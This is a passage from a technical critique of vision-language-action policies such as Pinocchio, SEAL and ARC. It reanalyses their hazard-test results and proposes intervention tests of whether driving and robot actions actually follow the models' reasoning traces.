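This should make the policy more sensitive to its text, yet overall consistency was only 0.5 points higher than with training on path error, and the two checks that involve the path got slightly worse. One reason may be that the reward, like ARC's penalty, only pushes the action away from its original value. If someone replaces "lane keeping" with "turn right", the reward can rise as much when the policy becomes less certain about its action as when it turns right.

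Alternatively, the policy may have become more responsive, but the checks didn't detect it because they cover only unedited traces. Foutter and colleagues don't report how far swapping the trace moves the path of any of these policies. That comparison would show whether the Pinocchio policy, which has the most consistent traces, also has the path that depends most on them.

Rewarding traces that made the policy's own path more likely worked worst. This reward can favour a trace that makes the policy more certain of a bad path. Ganai and colleagues use a related measure, but theirs favours traces that predict the demonstrator's action.

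A better training signal would give the new trace its own correct action. In LIBERO-Goal, for instance, researchers could pair one image and an ambiguous instruction with two traces, each with its own matching action. The policy could then reduce its error only by using the trace.

### The hazard test

The strongest claim for Pinocchio concerns rare events. The team used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle coming the wrong way or a falling cyclist, to each camera image from 66 German scenes. Gemini then compared each policy's output before and after the edit, judging whether the text identified the hazard and described a suitable reaction, whether the path was a sensible response, and whether the text and path matched.

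Each policy gets one score per scene under the paper's formula, so the reported percentages correspond to the numbers of successes below. The last column shows how often the words and the path would both be right if they were independent.

| Policy | Words | Path | Overall | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Similarity to a reference | 6 | 14 | 3 | 1.3 |
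| Low path error | 11 | 16 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1.7 |

The paper describes the overall result, 7.6% against 4.6% for Alpamayo, as a 1.6-fold improvement. That is five scenes against three, a difference of about 0.7 standard errors. (Alpamayo's percentages fit 65 scenes, so Gemini may have been unable to score one.)

Pinocchio's path responded correctly in 21 scenes, compared with 16 for the matched policy trained on path error alone, a gap of only about one standard error. The gap with Alpamayo, which responded correctly in ten scenes, is better evidence of a real difference, but Alpamayo is a different model with different training.

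There is also little sign that Pinocchio's words and path responded together. The words responded correctly in 12 scenes and the path in 21, so chance alone would give about four scenes with both. The overall score counts five, but Gemini scored the overall response separately, so this is only a rough comparison.

Foutter and colleagues treat the scores as a sign of direction, not a measure of driving ability, because none of the policies had trained on AI-generated images. The test is also open loop, so it can't show whether the car would have avoided the hazard. Even with a lenient significance threshold, the test would need about 800 scenes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 4.6% and 7.6%.

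### When the policy follows a wrong trace

When actions follow the reasoning more closely, the policy succeeds less often with a wrong trace, so a larger share of traces has to be right to meet the break-even condition.

SEAL enforces wrong plans as well as correct ones, because GPT-4o compares the outcome with the policy's current subtask, not with the original instruction. If the user asked for the soup but the subtask is to pick up the butter, SEAL will reject an attempt that happens to pick up the soup. This matters little when the plans are almost always right, as they were on familiar tasks, but the policy may make more planning errors on new tasks.

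Pinocchio's reward partly guards against this by also checking the text against the image. Even so, the trained policy's scene description failed to match the image in 31% of German scenes, as judged by Gemini. If training did make the path depend more on the text, some of those errors would now affect the driving. Correcting them would help only if the policy used the corrected claims. DeepThinkVLA apparently didn't use such corrections when TRUST improved its traces.

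### Which methods tested the link by intervention

The methods differ in how directly they tested whether actions depend on traces.

| Method | Evidence about the link | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Agreement between the plan and the simulated outcome | Whether a different plan would produce a different action without selection |
| Action-predictive bootstrapping | Probability of the recorded action under different traces | Whether the final policy follows a trace that calls for another action |
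| ARC | Attention, and a comparison of actions under conflicting traces | Whether the action moves in the direction the new trace implies |
| Pinocchio | Agreement on five checks, and responses to edited images | Whether the path depends on the trace or only on the image |

Adding a hazard to an image can change the policy's action directly or through the reasoning trace. To separate the two routes, an experimenter could keep the edited image but insert the trace that the policy wrote for the original, hazard-free image. If the car still brakes, the image alone is enough to cause braking. The reverse test would keep the original image and insert the trace about the hazard. If the car brakes in that case, the trace is causing it to brake.
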